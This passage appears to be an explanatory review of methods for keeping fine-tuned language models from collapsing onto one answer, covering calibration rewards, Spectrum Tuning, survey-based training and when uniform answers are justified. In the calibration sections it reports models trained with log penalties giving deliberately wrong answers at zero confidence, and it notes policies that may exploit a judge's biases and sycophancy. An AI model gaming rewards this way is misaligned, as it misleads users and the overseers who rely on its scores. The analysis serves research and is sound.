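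*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, this loss penalizes the squared difference between the policy's share for each answer and a target share proportional to exp(r/α). On a benchmark of hard optimization problems, the average quality of solutions rose from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference solution's. Li and colleagues claim that a strong enough penalty makes the policy sample in the target shares, but they measure the policy's shares by average probability per token. By this measure, the two 200-token replies in the earlier example are nearly tied at 50.5% and 49.5%, even though one is 57 times as likely as the other.

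Diversity bonuses constrain the distribution of answers even less. GX-Chen and colleagues mention direct rewards for diverse output, bonuses for rarely seen outcomes, and methods such as diverse preference optimization (DivPO), which select varied training data. All of these can make a model less repetitive, but rewarding difference does not determine whether the model chooses tax cuts 10% or 55% of the time, so any agreement with the public would be accidental.

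### Setting the shares of opinions directly

Dierking and colleagues let the developer specify the shares. Their method, stance-distribution matching, keeps the usual reward and KL penalty and adds a penalty for straying from a target distribution q over opinions. With λ as the strength of the new penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(s_π ‖ q),

where s_π is the share of the policy's replies that express each opinion. (Dierking and colleagues write both strengths as inverses, so their β of 100 is 0.01 here.)

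They prove that the best policy differs from the ordinarily tuned one only in how often each opinion appears. For example, among replies that argue for job training, the relative probabilities are the same as under ordinary tuning, so the model still favors the replies that raters found better. The objective also avoids MARA's problem with counting texts, because splitting one reply into ten paraphrases with the same stance and the same total probability doesn't change the opinions' shares.

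The best shares are a weighted geometric average of the ordinary tuned model's shares and the target:

s(i) ∝ s_tuned(i)^(β/(λ+β)) × q(i)^(λ/(λ+β)).

Suppose ordinary tuning gives a 99.99/0.01 split, the target is 55/45, β is 0.1 and λ is 0.9. The target then has a weight of 0.9. The tuned model's odds of 9,999 to 1 shrink to 9,999^0.1, or about 2.5, and the target's odds of 1.22 become 1.20. Their product is about 3, which gives a 75/25 split. The minority answer's share rises from 0.01% to 25%, still well short of the 45% target. Raising λ to 9.9 would give 57/43, and lowering it to 0.1 would give 99/1.

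The new penalty limits how far reward can sharpen the split between opinions, so weakening the ordinary penalty no longer eliminates the minority. As β approaches zero with λ fixed, the odds between two opinions approach the target's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the difference in reward between the best reply for each. With λ = 1 and a target of 50/50, a reward gap from an 80/20 vote would produce an 80/20 split. Soft Preference Learning is designed to produce the same result at α = 1, but for texts instead of opinions.

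In practice, Dierking and colleagues pool the replies to all prompts that concern the same value, because estimating the shares of opinion for each prompt, as in the theory, would take many samples. A model could then meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and always taking the other side on the rest. They think the pooled target is arguably more natural, since what matters in use is how often each perspective appears overall. But someone who asks only about the minimum wage could still get the same side every time.

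They tried the method in two preliminary runs, using open-ended versions of the CDEval questions from their one-sided training experiment. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for another. They used a language model to identify the questions relevant to the target and rate each reply's stance from 1 to 7. With λ = 1 and β = 0.01, the target had a weight of 0.99 in the formula.

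In the first run, the KL divergence from the target on deference to authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. On the rewarded dimension, the model's default for the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%. In the second run, the divergence from the target on individualism fell from 1.12 to 0.67. So the method can steer one set of opinions while reward pushes another towards unanimity, though neither run came as close to its target as the theory allows.

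The target in the second result gave no weight to balanced replies, those rated 4, and Dierking and colleagues report that most of the gain came from a drop in such replies from 24% to 14%. Balanced replies alone account for about 1.11 of the 1.12 before training and 0.56 of the 0.67 after it, so the match to the target became slightly worse among replies that took a side. Dierking and colleagues point out that many of these questions also touched on the rewarded dimension, which kept pulling the answers in one direction.

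A target like this one penalizes a model for setting out both sides, so it works against Overton pluralism. A developer could give balanced replies a positive share, but the method leaves both that decision and the choice of population to whoever writes the target. The same language model judged the replies during training and in the final test, so the measurements would not distinguish a policy that had learned to exploit the judge's biases from one whose opinions had really spread out.

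## Training directly on scoring rules

An answer of "A" to the income question doesn't show whether the model gave A a probability of 55% or 99%. A scoring rule needs that probability, but reinforcement learning normally bases the reward only on the question and the sampled answer. A model that matches the survey and one that has collapsed onto A would get the same reward for answering "A", which is why such a reward favours a single answer.

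*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a paper on models that return a probability for each listed option instead of writing text, distinguishes the scoring rule, which defines the objective, from the gradient estimator, which determines how the training signal reaches the model's parameters. Researchers have connected the two in four ways: training on many human answers without reinforcement learning, having the model write down its probabilities, including the model's own probability in the reward, and scoring a group of samples together.

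### Learning from many people's answers

Supervised training already uses a strictly proper scoring rule, the log loss. A model trained on many people's answers to a question therefore minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who gave it. Training on the question once, with each answer weighted by its share, gives the same average loss. Both methods need data that include the disagreement.

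Sorensen and colleagues designed Spectrum Tuning around this idea. Their training data come from Spectrum Suite, a collection of more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, people's ratings, poems in a set form and draws from random distributions. Each training sequence has a description of a task followed by several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions. The algorithm works as follows:

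1. Choose a task and take its description and a set of examples. An example always has an output and may also have an input, such as a survey question.
2. Put the examples in random order and leave out the description 20% of the time.
3. Compute the log loss on the outputs only. If the description is missing, skip the first output too, because nothing indicates what it should be.
4. Update the model, and go through the data only once.

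The model predicts the first output from only the description and perhaps a question, so it gets the lowest expected loss by matching the full distribution of possible outputs. For later outputs, it can use the earlier ones to adjust its probabilities to the person or process that produced them. Training on the data only once limits memorization, which would let the model lower its training loss by giving each remembered answer nearly all the probability.

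Sorensen and colleagues tested the method on data from sources they left out of training. The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the true shares, averaged over the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

| Task | Base model | After Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| International surveys (GlobalOpinionQA) | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| UK residents' political opinions | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| Interest in particular books | 0.071 | 0.056 |
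| Personality questionnaire | 0.102 | 0.082 |
| Film ratings, good or bad | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Whether a number belongs to a set | 0.051 | 0.053 |
| Colour of a ball drawn from an urn | 0.085 | 0.035 |

Spectrum-tuned models did better than their base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. The largest improvement was on the urn task, where the prompt contains all the information needed. There was almost no change on UK political opinions. The method therefore seems to preserve a base model's existing information about the spread of opinion but add little to it. Preserving that information is still a considerable achievement, since the average divergence over all seven tasks was 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.228 for the companies' own instruction-tuned models.

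The Spectrum-tuned models also put more than 90% of their probability on valid answers, so their scores depend much less on rescaling than the base models' scores did.

Sorensen and colleagues trained on 3,900 sequences from tasks with correct answers and got an average divergence of 0.111, compared with 0.086 for 3,900 sequences from Spectrum Suite in the same format and with the same loss. A proper loss is therefore not enough if the data contain little variation. When they started Spectrum Tuning from the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the divergence was the same, 0.069. About 39,000 sequences were enough to reverse the loss of spread on these tasks.

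However, Spectrum-tuned models do worse than instruction-tuned models on general benchmarks, and about as well as the base models. They learn to continue a description with a plausible output rather than to help a user. In a test with chat requests, they often ignored instructions such as "In five words". Sorensen and colleagues think that giving the best single reply and matching a distribution may conflict so much that developers will need a separate model for each.

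*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trains models directly on the share of survey respondents who chose each answer. Its dataset, SubPOP, pairs survey questions with the distribution of answers in particular groups, and is 6.5 times as large as earlier datasets of this kind. Fine-tuning on it reduced the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers by 32% to 46% compared with the best alternatives. The paper attributes this to surveys explicitly linking a group's identity to its opinions, which ordinary training text rarely does. The method produces a good predictor of survey answers, but the results don't show how the same model would reply to someone who asks for the best way to reduce inequality.

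### Scoring probabilities that the model writes

A reward for a single response can score a whole distribution if the response states that distribution. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies this to autoraters, which are language models that judge other models' responses. The autorater writes the probability p that a rater will prefer a given response. The actual vote, y, is 1 if the rater prefers that response and 0 otherwise. The reward is 1 − (p − y)², or 0 if the autorater's text contains no readable number.

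If 80% of raters prefer the response, an autorater that writes 80% scores 0.84 on average, while one that writes 100% scores 0.80. The paper proves that the best policy writes the true share every time. The autorater can learn this share from individual votes, because they average out to it. Its output hardly varies, but the percentage it writes preserves the disagreement among raters.

Damani and colleagues use a similar reward for models that must also answer the question. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a model reasons, gives an answer and states its confidence q. It earns

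1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong.

This is the ordinary reward for correctness minus a Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p. The expected reward is then p², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability.

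Suppose RLCR is applied to a contested question, such as the income question, and an answer counts as correct when it matches that of a randomly chosen respondent. Under the same formula, answering A with 55% confidence receives an average reward of 0.30, while answering B with 20% confidence receives 0.04. The best policy would therefore answer A every time with 55% confidence. RLCR calibrates the stated confidence but leaves the answers as collapsed as the ordinary reward does.

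Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on questions with correct answers. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, with one or both of those paragraphs removed from many prompts. When rewarded only for correctness, the model had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it assigned 100% confidence to every answer. With RLCR, accuracy was 62.1% and the error was 0.03. On maths problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

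The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets the HotpotQA models had not trained on, calibration error averaged 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. An error of 0.21 is still too large for a user to trust the stated percentages on unfamiliar subjects. The RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

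### Why some penalties reward deliberate errors

Replacing the Brier penalty with a log penalty can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest attempt. If q is the model's stated confidence, the reward becomes 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that has a 55% chance of being right, and reports 55% confidence, averages −0.14. If it instead gives a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near zero, it scores about 0. The deliberate error scores higher on average whenever the model's chance of being right is below 65%.

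Damani and colleagues identified this flaw theoretically. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that it also occurs in training. The table gives the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on another version of HotpotQA with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
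| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on hard questions, where an honest attempt earns the least reward. On DeepMath, a set of difficult maths problems, both the doubled Brier penalty and the log penalty reduced accuracy almost to zero. Some models replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But on BigMath, where the model was already right on most problems, the log penalty lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32% to 27%.

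The doubled Brier penalty shows that bounding a penalty isn't enough. With a weight of k, the average reward for an honest answer is p − kp(1 − p). For k = 2 this is negative whenever p is below 50%, so a deliberate error earns more. For k up to 1 it never falls below zero and always rises with p. Tan and colleagues also found that a log penalty with a weight of about 0.19 did no visible harm. They suggest keeping stated confidence at least 1/203 away from 0 and 1, the range in which this weight is safe in theory.

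This matters more on contested questions because even the most popular answer may have a low share. In the income example, A's 55% share is below the log penalty's 65% threshold, so the policy that maximizes reward would give an answer that no respondent chose and assign it zero confidence.

### Several answers in one response

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended RLCR to lists. The model writes several different answers, usually three, with a confidence for each. Its reward is the number of correct answers in the list minus their average Brier penalty, counting both right and wrong answers in the average. If "correct" again means matching a randomly chosen respondent, the best three-item list for the income question is A, B and C with confidences of 55%, 20% and 15%. Every user would then see the two most popular minority answers and their approximate support.

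Puri and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical diagnosis, using cases whose symptoms fit several conditions. They compared a model trained to list three diagnoses with three separate samples from a model trained to give one. With rewards for correctness only, training on lists raised coverage, the score for correct diagnoses found, from 0.62 to 0.79, but lowered the accuracy of the top answer from 50% to 42%. With the calibration rewards added, coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.77 and top-answer accuracy fell from 55% to 43%.

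The list format may explain much of this fall. When Puri and colleagues asked for three diagnoses from the model trained on single answers, its first answer was also right 42% of the time, but its coverage rose only to 0.67. Training on lists therefore improved coverage without reducing the accuracy of the first answer any further. The trade-off also didn't appear on every task. On HotpotQA the top answer was equally accurate with both methods, and on programming exercises its accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

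Training on lists also produced more variety. Across 30 diagnoses per case, the model trained on lists gave about eight different ones, compared with four for the model trained on single answers. A list of three answers took 56% as many tokens as three separate responses.

The stated confidences were less reliable on HotpotQA. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its lists included the correct answer. Puri and colleagues attribute this to a habit that training failed to overcome. The same habit might do less harm on a survey question with a fixed set of options, where probabilities should add up to 100%, but the study didn't test opinion questions. A model could also give probabilities that add up to 100% without a good estimate of the share of people who choose each option.

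### Putting the model's own probability in the reward

The model doesn't have to write its probabilities if the training software can read them. Suppose it samples answer a with probability p_a, and let c_a be 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if not. The reward is

r_a = c_a − p_a.

A correct answer earns less if the model already considered it likely, and a wrong answer costs more.

Antunes and colleagues give a short proof that this reward leads to the Brier loss. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters in the direction r_a ∇ln p_a, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. The average update weights each answer by its probability. Since p_a ∇ln p_a = ∇p_a, that average is

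Σ p_a (c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The last sum is the Brier loss, so training reduces it on average, even though each update uses only one sampled answer.

On the income question, c_a can be 1 if a randomly chosen respondent picked answer a and 0 otherwise. Its average is the survey share q_a, so the average reward for the answer is q_a − p_a. If the model answers in the shares 70/15/10/5, the average reward is −0.15 for A and +0.05 for each of the other three. Training makes the model answer A less often, even though A is the most popular answer, and the average rewards reach zero when the model's shares match the survey's.

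In the proof, the p_a in the reward stays fixed during each update. If a developer instead maximized the average reward as a function of the probabilities, the objective would be Σ p_a(q_a − p_a), and the best policy would give the four answers 40%, 22.5%, 20% and 17.5% of the time. The same reward formula can therefore produce either the right distribution or one that is too flat, depending on how the software computes the gradient.

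Judging a method by its name is therefore risky. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* describes a system called RLCD², whose reward is the probability of the correct answer with a penalty for length, and warns against assuming that this reward is a proper scoring rule. Without the length penalty, the reward would be the linear score, which favours certainty.

Antunes and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is useful here only when a developer learns the outcome of the chosen answer and nothing about the alternatives. For example, an office that sends a letter to one department may learn that the department was wrong without learning which one was right. When the correct answer is known, applying the scoring rule directly has the same optimum and avoids sampling noise. Gan and colleagues compared the two approaches on about 10,000 decisions, most with correct answers, and got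 71.7% accuracy with reinforcement learning and 72.0% with supervised training.

The supervised method is usually simpler for multiple-choice questions, because a survey records every respondent's choice. Free text is harder because no software can add up the probabilities of all the replies that express a given opinion.

### Scoring a group of samples

Counting answers in a group of samples avoids that sum. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used such counts to train a small Qwen model to sample from distributions it could already describe. Before this training, the model sampled poorly, giving "Heads" a probability of 67.8% when the prompt described a coin that lands on heads 0.5% of the time.

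GRPO produces no update when every response in a group gets the same reward, so it can't train a model using a single score for how closely the group's shares match the target.

Arabi and colleagues instead give each response its own reward, which they call the witness advantage:

A_i = 2 × (target share of the answer − its share among the other responses).

Suppose 60 of the 64 responses in a group answer A to the income question, two answer B and two answer C. For each A response, 59 of the other 63 responses, or 94%, also answer A, so its reward is 2 × (0.55 − 0.94), or about −0.77. The reward is 0.37 for each B response and 0.27 for each C response. No response answers D, so D gains probability only indirectly, when A loses it.

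This is closely related to the reward of correctness minus probability. If we average that reward over respondents, double it and replace the exact probability with a count, we get the witness advantage. Arabi and colleagues prove that its expected update also reduces the squared distance Σ(p_a − q_a)². Leaving a response out of its own count avoids a bias towards fewer answers. GRPO subtracts the group average, which adds back a little of that bias, but for groups of 64 this shifts the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation.

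The size of the reward matters for rare answers. Arabi and colleagues tried a version that used only the reward's sign, which shows whether an answer is too common or too rare. With groups of 64, that version keeps raising the probability of an answer with a 0.1% target until it reaches about 1.1%. The full reward doesn't have this flaw, but squared distance still gives little weight to small minorities. If a model drops a view held by 1% of people and gives that share to A, the squared distance rises by only 0.0002, whereas the log loss becomes infinite.

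In one experiment, a model was trained on 80 artificial distributions and tested on 100 from families it had not seen. Excess total variation, the distance from the target beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance, fell from 0.589 to 0.376 after reinforcement learning with the witness advantage and to 0.406 after supervised training on the log loss. Supervised training fitted the training distributions better, but it cut the model's MMLU score from 58.4% to 48.2% and its IFEval score from 51.2% to 28.1%. The witness advantage left both scores nearly unchanged. This strongly favours reinforcement learning for developers who want to keep a working assistant, though the comparison covers only one model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

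In a second experiment, Arabi and colleagues trained the model on urn draws and on opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Each opinion prompt stated how people in a country had answered and asked the model to draw one answer from that distribution. Training removed 80% to 92% of the excess total variation on new prompts of both kinds, and 61% to 72% on an unseen task about book preferences. The model's MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

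These prompts state the correct shares, so a good score shows that the model can sample from them, but not that it can estimate what people think. A version that omits the shares is more informative, because the model must infer them from the balls in the urn or the respondents' country. On that version, training removed 56% to 69% of the excess. That figure covers both urns and opinions, but it suggests that training a model to sample also helps it use what it has already learned about a population. Jang and colleagues had found that tuned models can describe distributions they can't sample from, and this method directly reduces that gap.

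Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, also score a group of samples together, but without any target shares. They use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method from survey research for encouraging honest answers when nobody can check them. Each response gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be in the group. Its reward has two parts:

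- **Information score:** ln(actual share of the answer / its predicted share), where the predicted share is the geometric mean of the group's predictions.
- **Prediction score:** minus the KL divergence between the group's actual shares and the response's own prediction.

An answer gets a high information score when it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose every response includes a prediction that 20% will answer "true", and 30% do. "True" scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, while "false" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. The minority answer scores higher here, which can't happen with a reward for agreeing with the group.

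Mytsyk and colleagues wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated view. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on true/false questions, each paired with a user's opinion, without giving it the correct answers. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when an opinion was stated rose from 80% to 93%. These results are for factual questions and don't show that the method preserves a range of opinions.

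There are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, if every response in a group gives the same answer and predicts that answer with certainty, they all score zero, so training makes no update and a collapsed model stays collapsed. Two of their runs ended in that state. Second, the model is prompted to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", but its prediction is scored against its own samples. On a contested question, a model that answered A 99% of the time would get the best prediction score by stating that 99% of people choose A. Training could therefore damage the knowledge of public opinion that tuned models still have.

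### Calibrated to the data supplied

The results on matching a spread of opinion come from Spectrum Tuning, SubPOP and *Sample What You Say*, which all use human answers or the share of people who gave each answer. *Judging with Confidence* deals with preferences between responses. The experiments with RLCR and lists of answers use questions that have correct answers, so the support for applying those methods to contested questions is mathematical rather than experimental. Mytsyk and colleagues did train on some debate questions without correct answers, but on those they measured whether the model kept its first answer under pressure, not how its answers were distributed.

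Under a proper scoring rule, the distribution that scores best is the one that produced the training answers, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "proper" may suggest. Developers can check answers to factual questions against the world, but they have no such check for contested questions, where the choice of respondents determines the result.

Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of respondents from two countries. One country splits 80/20 on a policy and the other 30/70. If the prompts don't name the country, the best possible model predicts 55/45, which matches neither. Naming the country would fix this, but the same problem can arise with age, religion or anything else the prompt omits. Repeating one country's data ten times would also change the optimum, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

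Training on proper scoring rules also preserves errors in the answers. In the earlier example, where coin-flip votes turn an 80/20 split into 65/35, a perfectly trained model would reproduce the 65/35. This training doesn't separate careless answers from sincere ones any better than preference tuning does, so developers have to clean the data first.

Developers can even choose a target that no group of people produced. When Gan and colleagues removed the key evidence from a question, they trained their model to give every option the same probability. Equal probabilities are a sensible way to show that the evidence is missing, but the same loss could have trained the model toward any other target, including one that gave a developer's favourite policy 90%.

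The guarantee also covers only the kind of prompt used in training. Spectrum Tuning and *Sample What You Say* use prompts for one output from a described population or process, so neither guarantees a spread of answers when a user simply asks which policy is best.

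## When one answer is the right output

Suppose a well-calibrated model gives one answer to a factual question a probability of 70% and another answer 30%. If only a correct answer has any value, the model should always give the more probable one, which will be right 70% of the time. If it instead samples its answer from those probabilities, it will be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Sampling lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points and has no benefit for users who just want the fact.

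### What the answer is for

In decision theory, the best output is the one with the lowest expected loss, where the loss measures how bad each output would be in each possible case. The best output can therefore differ even when the probabilities are the same. Suppose a repair has a 45% chance of costing $100, a 35% chance of costing $200 and a 20% chance of costing $1,000. Someone who wins a bet only by naming the exact price should say $100. The estimate with the smallest average error is $200, and the one with the smallest average squared error is $315, which isn't a possible price. An insurer who wants to know the risk of a large bill needs the 20% probability, which none of those three estimates provides.

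A forecaster should report the whole distribution, because readers with different things at stake will use it differently. A survey simulator should produce varied answers drawn from the distribution, because a pollster can't use a thousand simulated respondents who all choose A.

The income question has no correct answer to reward. Rewarding agreement with a randomly chosen respondent would favour A, but it assumes people ask the question to hear the most common opinion. Suppose instead that a reply helps a reader if it includes the policy they would find most convincing after seeing all the arguments, and that readers would divide 55/20/15/10 among the four policies. Suppose also that including that policy is worth 1, and that each policy in the reply subtracts 0.12 for reading time. A reply about A alone is then worth 0.43 on average, one about A and B 0.51, one about A, B and C 0.54,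 and one about all four 0.52.

The best output under this loss is a single reply that covers three policies, and every user should get it. The reply leaves out tax cuts because 10% of readers is too few to justify the extra length. If the length penalty were only 0.05 per policy, the best reply would cover all four.

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) classifies tasks by whether variation in a model's output helps or harms. Variation counts as error when the goal is factual accuracy ("madness") and as creativity when the goal is to be useful and interesting to a user ("magic"). Uniformity counts as reliability when the goal is safety ("heaven"), but it erases or stereotypes some groups when the goal is fair representation ("sin").

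One question can involve several aims. In Dhingra's example, replies to "How should I manage my severe chronic pain?" should always give the same medical facts and the same caution about doses, along with a variety of treatments. But that variety belongs inside the reply, and every patient could receive the same list. Dhingra recognizes that variety can appear within a reply or between replies but counts both as heterogeneity, so the framework doesn't settle whether a model that gives everyone the same balanced reply has failed. Dhingra also leaves open how to resolve conflicts between aims.

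### Four cases for concentration

Suppose 30% of a country's adults believe that vaccines cause autism. A model that gave answers in the same proportion as the population would mislead about 30% of the parents who asked. The evidence settles this question, so the model should say no every time and mention the 30% only when someone asks what people believe.

This case is weaker when a question mixes facts with values, as the income question does. Economists disagree about the empirical question of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate, and weighing those losses against higher pay is a question of values. A model that presents one estimate of job losses as settled also partly answers the policy question. Some factual questions also have more than one right answer. Dhingra gives the example of who was president of the United States in 2025, which changed on 20 January.

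Concentration is also harmful when the most probable answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Someone who asks five times has a 91% chance of seeing both answers, which is at least a warning. If tuning raises the wrong answer to 99%, that chance falls to about 5%, and majority voting can't correct the error. A model can safely give one answer to a doubtful question only if it expresses the doubt in some other way, such as by stating its confidence.

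Refusing dangerous requests is the clearest case for a uniform response, because one failure is enough to do harm. If a model refuses 99% of requests for instructions on building a weapon, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting them at least once. Dhingra notes that the model must also refuse when the request is paraphrased, translated or framed as role-play.

But only the decision to withhold the instructions has to be uniform. The wording can vary, and the model can still help with a legitimate purpose behind the request, an approach called safe completion. Safety training can also narrow outputs that have nothing to do with danger. Dhingra cites research in which reward models gave lower scores to text in African American English.

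Fairness between users is another reason to give everyone the same answer. If a benefits office's chatbot tells 80% of people in the same situation that they qualify and 20% that they don't, two such people will get different answers 32% of the time. According to Dhingra, businesses treat this kind of inconsistency as a compliance failure, and some laws require companies to be able to trace and audit high-stakes outputs.

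However, consistency across a whole society can be less fair. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model, and it gives each applicant the same verdict every time, the chance is 20%. Each employer treats applicants consistently, but a good applicant whom the model misjudges is rejected by all ten.

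In the remaining case, raters disagree only because some of them make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues compare sharpening these votes to taking a majority vote. If each rater independently picks the better of two replies 63% of the time, the majority of 25 raters will be right about 91% of the time, so a model should follow the majority.

Asking the same people again can help separate such errors from sincere disagreement. If each vote independently has a 63% chance of being right, a rater will vote the same way twice only 53% of the time. If the votes reflect firm opinions, raters will repeat them nearly every time. Most real data will fall in between, like the repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. Even when all the disagreement comes from error, the majority can mislead if the errors share a cause. For example, if most raters mistake familiar wording for accuracy, a larger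 majority only makes that mistake look more certain.

### Each user sees one draw

None of these arguments justifies always answering A to the income question, because it isn't a settled fact, a dangerous request or a case of careless voting. That doesn't mean a model should answer in the shares 55/20/15/10. If 1,000 people each asked such a model once, 550 would read only the case for a higher minimum wage and 100 would read only the case for tax cuts. They couldn't tell from the reply that it was drawn at random, or whether 55% or 10% of the public held the view it expressed.

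The replies are representative as a set, but nobody reads the whole set. A user who asked five times would see 2.6 of the four policies on average, and would need to ask 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the case for tax cuts. People would rightly object to a doctor who chose between treatments by lottery, even if the odds matched how often other doctors prescribed each one, and would want to hear the options instead.

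Defenders of proportional answers can reply that a model's effect on the public depends on all its answers together. Suppose that each year a random 10% of the population asks a model about income inequality, and each person adopts the view the answer favours. If the model always favours view A, support for A rises from 55% to 59.5% after one year and to 84% after ten. If the model favours each view as often as the public holds it, support for each view stays the same on average.

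A balanced reply isn't automatically neutral by this standard. Support for A falls from 55% to 35% in ten years if the reply converts readers to the four policies in equal numbers, but stays at 55% if readers keep their original views. Real people don't change their minds so mechanically, but the calculation shows that a small bias in one reply can add up when millions of people read it.

It is less clear that a model should keep public opinion where it is. If new evidence showed that job training works much better than a higher minimum wage, support for training ought to rise, and a model that kept repeating the old shares of opinion would slow that change. The concern about aggregate influence is a good reason not to always favour A, but it only weakly supports treating current opinion as the ideal.

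Developers can also vary what people read without withholding views from anyone. Every reply could cover all four policies while the order, examples and supporting evidence change from user to user. If readers give most weight to whatever comes first, rotating the order would spread that advantage across the policies. Varying the examples and evidence would reduce the risk that millions of people learn the same two arguments for each policy.

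Proportional sampling makes more sense when the output has to take one position. Suppose 30 students each ask for a sample essay that recommends one policy for reducing inequality. A collapsed model would write all 30 essays in favour of a higher minimum wage, while a model that sampled from the survey would write about 16 or 17, along with six for job training, four or five for a basic income and three for tax cuts. Each student asked for one view, so an essay defending one policy leaves out nothing the student requested. Even here, asking which policy the student wants to defend would usually be better.

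### Balance, abstention and adaptation

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposes a definition of balance, called maximum equal approval, that developers could test. An answer on a controversial topic should win approval from as many people as possible on each side, and from the same percentage of each side. People approve of an answer if they agree that it fairly includes their perspective.

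Suppose 90% of the left and 60% of the right approve of one reply, while 70% of each side approve of another. If the sides are equal in size, the first reply has the higher average approval, 75% against 70%, but the second is better by Stray's definition because both sides approve of it equally. The size of each side doesn't matter under this definition, so a view that 10% of people hold has the same claim to fair treatment as one that 90% hold. This aim is very different from matching the share of the public that holds each view.

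Stray rejects some simpler definitions of neutrality. A machine whose goal was to leave people's beliefs unchanged would have an incentive to lie to anyone about to change their mind. Accuracy isn't enough either, because a selection of true facts can deceive.

Read strictly, maximum equal approval ranks a reply with 50% approval on both sides above one with 90% and 89%, so a practical version would need to tolerate small gaps. One side could also withhold its approval until the reply presented a false claim as an open question. The definition therefore works best after someone has separated the settled facts from the disagreement.

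Models can also decline to take a side. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, reports that judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice. An empty refusal avoids bias but is useless, whereas a reply that endorses no one can still help by explaining where the candidates differ.

Abstention may also hide a lean instead of removing it. Researchers at Convovo, a design studio led by a Cornell professor, told two models to name one candidate to vote for in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers used a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

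The objection is fair, and the 2 in 576 figure supports it. Most people who ask ChatGPT for voting advice don't get an endorsement. But the forced choices still matter wherever software built on the same model has to choose, for example when it ranks articles or picks which candidate's statement to summarize first. They also show that variety between companies is a poor substitute for variety within a model. The two models agreed in less than 10% of races, so together they offered both parties' candidates, but someone who used only one of them would nearly always have gotten the same party's candidate.

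The other option is to adapt to the user. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default when a model lacks context, provided that the model drops it once the context is clear. In their example, an assistant that suggests a recipe with animal products should switch to a vegan one if the context shows that the user is vegan.

A vegan's diet shows what that person wants to eat, but a user's politics don't determine which policy would reduce inequality. Suppose a model guessed every user's opinion on the income question correctly and repeated it back. The 550 supporters of A would read the case for A, and the 100 supporters of tax cuts the case for tax cuts. The replies would match the survey perfectly, but nobody would read an argument for a policy they didn't already support. Distributional calibration can't distinguish this from random sampling, so it isn't enough to test whether a model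 exposes people to a range of views.

Dhingra warns of the same danger in the form of filter bubbles and sycophancy, and adds that personalization can reinforce stereotypes. Tameez reports that ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice differed significantly in structure when its memory of the user was on, although it rarely made endorsements with memory on or off. A sensible rule would be for a model to adapt to what users say about their circumstances and goals, and to argue for one side when they ask, but not to infer their politics and then agree with them.

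### Choosing the population, the date and the exclusions

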